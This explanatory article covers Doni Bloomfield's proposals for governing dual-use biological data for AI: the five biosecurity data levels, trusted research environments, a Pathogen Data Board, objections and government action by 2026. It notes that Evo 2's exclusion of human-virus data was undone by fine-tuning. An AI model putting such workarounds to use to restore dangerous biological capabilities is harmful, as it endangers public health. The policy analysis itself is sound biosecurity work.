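Bloomfield and Gordon would use public reserves and specialist regulators for some essential industries, and ordinary business law elsewhere. They also propose a new kind of lawsuit. At present, someone who loses money because of a stranger's carelessness usually cannot sue unless they were also injured or their property was damaged. A hotel that lost guests when Southwest Airlines cancelled thousands of flights in 2022, for example, would have had no claim. Bloomfield and Gordon would keep this rule in most cases, partly because business lost by one hotel may go to another, and partly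 because courts could not handle all the claims.

They would make an exception for what they call economic public nuisance. The original public-nuisance cases were about people who blocked roads and waterways, and the authors think electricity and payment systems now play a similar role. Only a government could sue, and only when a central company had unreasonably failed to perform a contract and caused serious public harm. Normally, the company would also have to face little competition. These limits should prevent a flood of lawsuits. A judge would still have to decide, after a disaster, how much preparation would have been reasonable before it, and the authors think specialist regulators may answer that sort of question better.

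### The Greenwall project

In May 2025, the Greenwall Foundation gave Bloomfield an award for early-career faculty for his project *Confronting the Bioethical and Public Health Challenges of Generative AI*, according to the foundation's *Foundation Announces Greenwall Faculty Scholars Class of 2028* (2025). In it, he returns to the risks of knowledge, combining a survey of AI's biosecurity risks, a history of controls on dual-use information and a framework for new rules.

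His work on export controls is most useful for the historical task. The foundation describes that task as an empirical evaluation, so he has to ask both whether the controls were lawful and whether they worked. Their success is hard to measure because nobody can count the weapons that people would otherwise have made. Their drawbacks are easier to find. In the 1990s, for example, the American government required a licence to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption code, challenged the rules as a violation of free speech. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing.

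In the framework, export controls are only one of the available tools. Bloomfield has also studied how the government uses patent law and research grant conditions to reduce biological risks from AI, according to the Greenwall Foundation. In 2026 he and his colleagues published a more specific proposal in *Science* to control some of the data used to train biological models.

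## What does he propose for dangerous biological data?

Bloomfield wants governments to control access to a small share of the data that scientists will collect about pathogens, so that fewer people can train a dangerous AI model on it. In the *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and ten colleagues (2026) asked governments and research funders to restrict this data and leave almost all other data open. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) described the technical controls and the institutions in more detail in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Bloomfield, Pannu and Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND contributed equally to that paper.

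### From Asilomar to *Science*

In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. Their statement shaped the rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It also influenced biosafety levels, the grades of precaution that laboratories still use. A 50th anniversary summit in February 2025 ended without a joint statement, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Participants instead spent three months drafting 27 "entreaties", each needing support from at least a tenth of attendees.

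*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* (Bromberg, Altman and colleagues, 2025) is the entreaty on AI. More than 100 researchers endorsed it. The *Science* abstract is clear that they endorsed this earlier entreaty, and that the new proposal expands on its call for controls on access to data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) instead reported that they had backed a framework for governing some biological data like health records, which sounds like the proposal in *Science*.

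The entreaty was more tentative, listing tiered access among several possible safeguards and warning that many of these still needed development or proper evaluation. Rice University describes the entreaty's "data access levels" as a way to sort AI models by risk. The five levels in the later papers therefore came from a much smaller group. Four of the twelve *Science* authors, including Inglesby and Pannu, had joined the entreaty, but Bloomfield had not.

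### Why control the data?

Bloomfield now thinks models are too cheap to build for governments to regulate them easily. Data on how a pathogen behaves is harder to get, because it comes from experiments that take money, expertise and a laboratory. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that this could make the data a useful choke point.

The plan only works if a model without the data is much less capable, and there is some evidence for this. The developers of the protein model ESM3 compared versions trained with and without viral proteins, and the version trained without them did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2's developers, like Evo's, left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, said its performance on the tasks of concern was effectively random.

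Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This shows that the data matters, but leaving it out protected Evo 2 no better than it had protected the original Evo. Rice University reports that a user added the data back within a month of publication.

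As an example of what is now possible, Bloomfield cites the Stanford work on viruses that kill *E. coli*, which he described to Fordham Now as "our first examples of AI-designed viruses". He asked what would happen if people tried to optimise a virus that infects humans. In May 2026 he discussed the subject again on the legal podcast National Security Law Today, in the episode *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI with Doni Bloomfield*, which covered the treatments such research could produce and the risks of open access.

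### The five levels

The proposal sorts data into biosecurity data levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it. Each level keeps the controls of the one below and adds more.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with usage logs and download limits |
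| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity and a hardware security key |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as contagiousness, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of a stated use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Pre-screening and the closest monitoring |

The names echo biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond. Data at BDL-3 need not come from a laboratory at biosafety level 3.

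Pannu guessed that about 99 percent of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. She acknowledged the uncertainty, since nobody keeps a full list of such datasets and private research is especially hard to see. BDL-1 is broader than the word "narrow" suggests. As drafted, it could cover any new genetic sequence of a virus that infects people, cows or tomatoes. Public health and farm laboratories produce these routinely, so many people would have to meet the level's conditions, though these are light.

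Some of the suggested security tools are not ready. A hidden watermark could help officials trace leaked data to its source, but it is hard to make one that survives editing. Decoy records can expose an intruder, but they must not end up in legitimate research. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to keep data hidden for long from the people working with it.

### One dataset from plan to use

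For the upper levels, Bloomfield proposes trusted research environments, an idea he borrows from genetic privacy. These are secure systems in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data without downloading it. In the United Kingdom, researchers use OpenSAFELY to study the health records of about 95 percent of the population. They submit code, and the system runs it without showing them the records.

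Suppose a university laboratory wants to measure how changes in a respiratory virus affect how well a vaccine protects people. The results would help vaccine designers, but could also train an AI model to defeat the vaccine. Before collecting the data, the lead scientist would classify it, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the government. If the scientist chose BDL-3, a university or regional committee would check that classification by a fixed deadline, and the scientist could appeal if the committee chose BDL-4 instead.

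The finished data would go into a trusted research environment instead of onto a public website. Bloomfield told Fordham Now that either the government or vetted private institutions could host it. Pannu preferred universities and large research collaborations, following government standards, because many researchers had been unhappy with systems that governments set up. Labenz asked Pannu whether the laboratory would then have to delete its own copy, and she did not give a definite answer. A forgotten copy on an ordinary university server could undo much of the protection.

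Next, a scientist at another university wants to train a model to forecast which variants the vaccine will miss. She would prove her identity and explain her purpose, and her institution would sign an agreement ruling out dangerous uses. Once approved, she would train the model inside the environment. A reviewer would check her results before they left the environment, and might release summary statistics but hold back a harmful sequence. If the data were hazardous enough, the model's weights would have to stay inside too. Pannu pointed out that publishing a model trained on secured data would defeat the purpose of securing it.

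Existing environments of this kind handle statistical work, and few if any have hosted a large AI training run. Such runs need expensive computing, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use, with fees covering some of the running costs.

### Who would make the rules?

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules, revise them regularly, and itself review the most worrying kinds of experiments.

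Much of the design responds to problems with earlier American oversight of research. The NIH has often written safety rules for research it also funds, and left much of the enforcement to committees at the institutions doing the work. Bloomfield and his colleagues, citing his working paper *How Grantmakers Govern*, think this gives too much authority to people who are not objective about the risks, and they want a neutral overseer instead.

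They also want faster decisions. NIH committees that decide who may see human genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained that some refusals seem arbitrary and are hard or impossible to appeal. Under the proposal, the government would guarantee a deadline for decisions on classification and access, and researchers could appeal to an independent body, as companies can at the Environmental Protection Agency. The proposal doesn't specify how long the deadline would be or what would happen if a reviewer missed it.

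The rules would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with federal grants. On their podcast, Rozenshtein and colleagues discussed enforcing the rules through conditions on NIH grants or a mandatory federal system. The authors prefer the mandatory system and would use grant conditions as a stopgap if Congress is slow. There is precedent for this in the early rules the NIH developed on human experiments at its own research hospital and on genetic engineering after the first Asilomar conference.

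An NIH-only stopgap would be quicker, but it would again miss companies without grants and leave the NIH judging research that it funds. The authors accept that such a system is undesirable. A federal mandate would fix both problems but would be more open to a free-speech challenge, like the one over encryption code in the 1990s. The longer paper cites free expression as a reason for caution but does not analyze the constitutional question.

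### Objections and the authors' replies

In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, Turner (2026) saw a tension between tiered controls and the need to share data quickly and widely in an emergency. Bloomfield and his co-authors would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but some of the most useful research comes years earlier. Pannu herself noted that the designers of COVID-19 vaccines could work quickly because earlier research on a related virus had shown them which protein to target. New research of that kind might well fall into the upper levels.

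Bloomfield answers that responsible scientists could still use the data, and that collecting it in one place could speed up vaccine design. His co-authors add that developers could publish their models with less worry if the data needed to make them dangerous were secure. Both arguments are plausible, but the first depends on a system that works well and approves people quickly. Academic promotion is another obstacle. Turner, who sits on promotion committees, says they reward open publication and rarely give credit for a controlled release. He was writing about models, but a scientist with a restricted dataset would have the same difficulty.

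The proposal would not restrict existing data, because nobody can take back what people have already downloaded. Bloomfield told Fordham Now that the target is data that "doesn't yet exist" and would produce especially dangerous models. This is a good reason to control data from detailed new experiments on what makes a virus spread, but a weaker reason to control new sequences from familiar virus families, since thousands of those are already public and were enough to restore some of Evo 2's missing abilities.

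Data produced abroad is harder to control because a dataset posted in one country is available in all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the system can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect countries to cooperate because none gains from the spread of these capabilities. Pannu argues that a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state, which could not easily protect its own people, and that China has as much reason as the United States to prevent one. According to Rozenshtein and colleagues, most of the data in the upper levels comes from the United States, so American rules could also achieve a lot at first. But governments that share an interest in controlling the data may still be unable to check on each other. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model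 can do if a state or company keeps its training data secret.

Classifying data by capability may be the most difficult part. The levels are based on the assumptions that a model learns abilities closely related to its data, and that data from experiments on what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. One of their examples is the Stanford work on viruses that kill bacteria, which is Bloomfield's best evidence of the danger but also evidence against an assumption behind his levels. They say the framework will need revision if future models can learn enough from sequences.

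The definitions are also vague. The authors criticise American policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because people will answer differently, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They describe the levels as preliminary and want the board to replace the general language with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Specific definitions would be easier to apply but would bring back some of the weaknesses of a list of named organisms.

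### Controlling the tools instead

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) instead proposes sorting the tools themselves into four levels of risk. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level, while users of the others would have to show that they were legitimate. The report was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats.

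The checks could be lighter if the developer kept the model on its own servers and let people use it over the internet. The developer could then monitor use and maintain safeguards that someone with a full copy could remove. Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3, letting anyone use a version online but allowing only academic and other non-commercial users to download the weights.

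The NTI plan can cover models trained on data that is already public, while Bloomfield's would not. But the NTI plan relies on developers, funders and hosting platforms to adopt the controls themselves, and a single developer can defeat it by openly publishing a capable model. Bloomfield's plan would keep the most dangerous data from careless developers.

Turner considers the two plans complementary. Carter and Butchello note that a skilled person with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can make an equivalent model, so controlling the data can also control the model. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (2026) supports using both plans because it attributes the danger to combinations of data, models and other tools.

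### What governments had done by late 2026

No government or funder appears to have adopted the biosecurity data levels by late 2026. In December 2025, Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, presented them to a House subcommittee. She asked Congress to have the White House science office develop a formal system of data controls. She also supported a bill for a "Web of Biological Data" with tiers of access. The idea for the Web came from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, which recommended a single point of entry where researchers could find high-quality data. In May 2026, Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposed a managed-access system for American biological data.

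The White House instead acted on laboratory work, ending federal funding on July 28, 2026 for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in specified ways. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

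In November the White House also required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that screen customers and orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on November 16, lists this policy and several pending bills, but no system of data tiers. One of the bills would set standards to make biological datasets ready for AI models. Bills that Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse.
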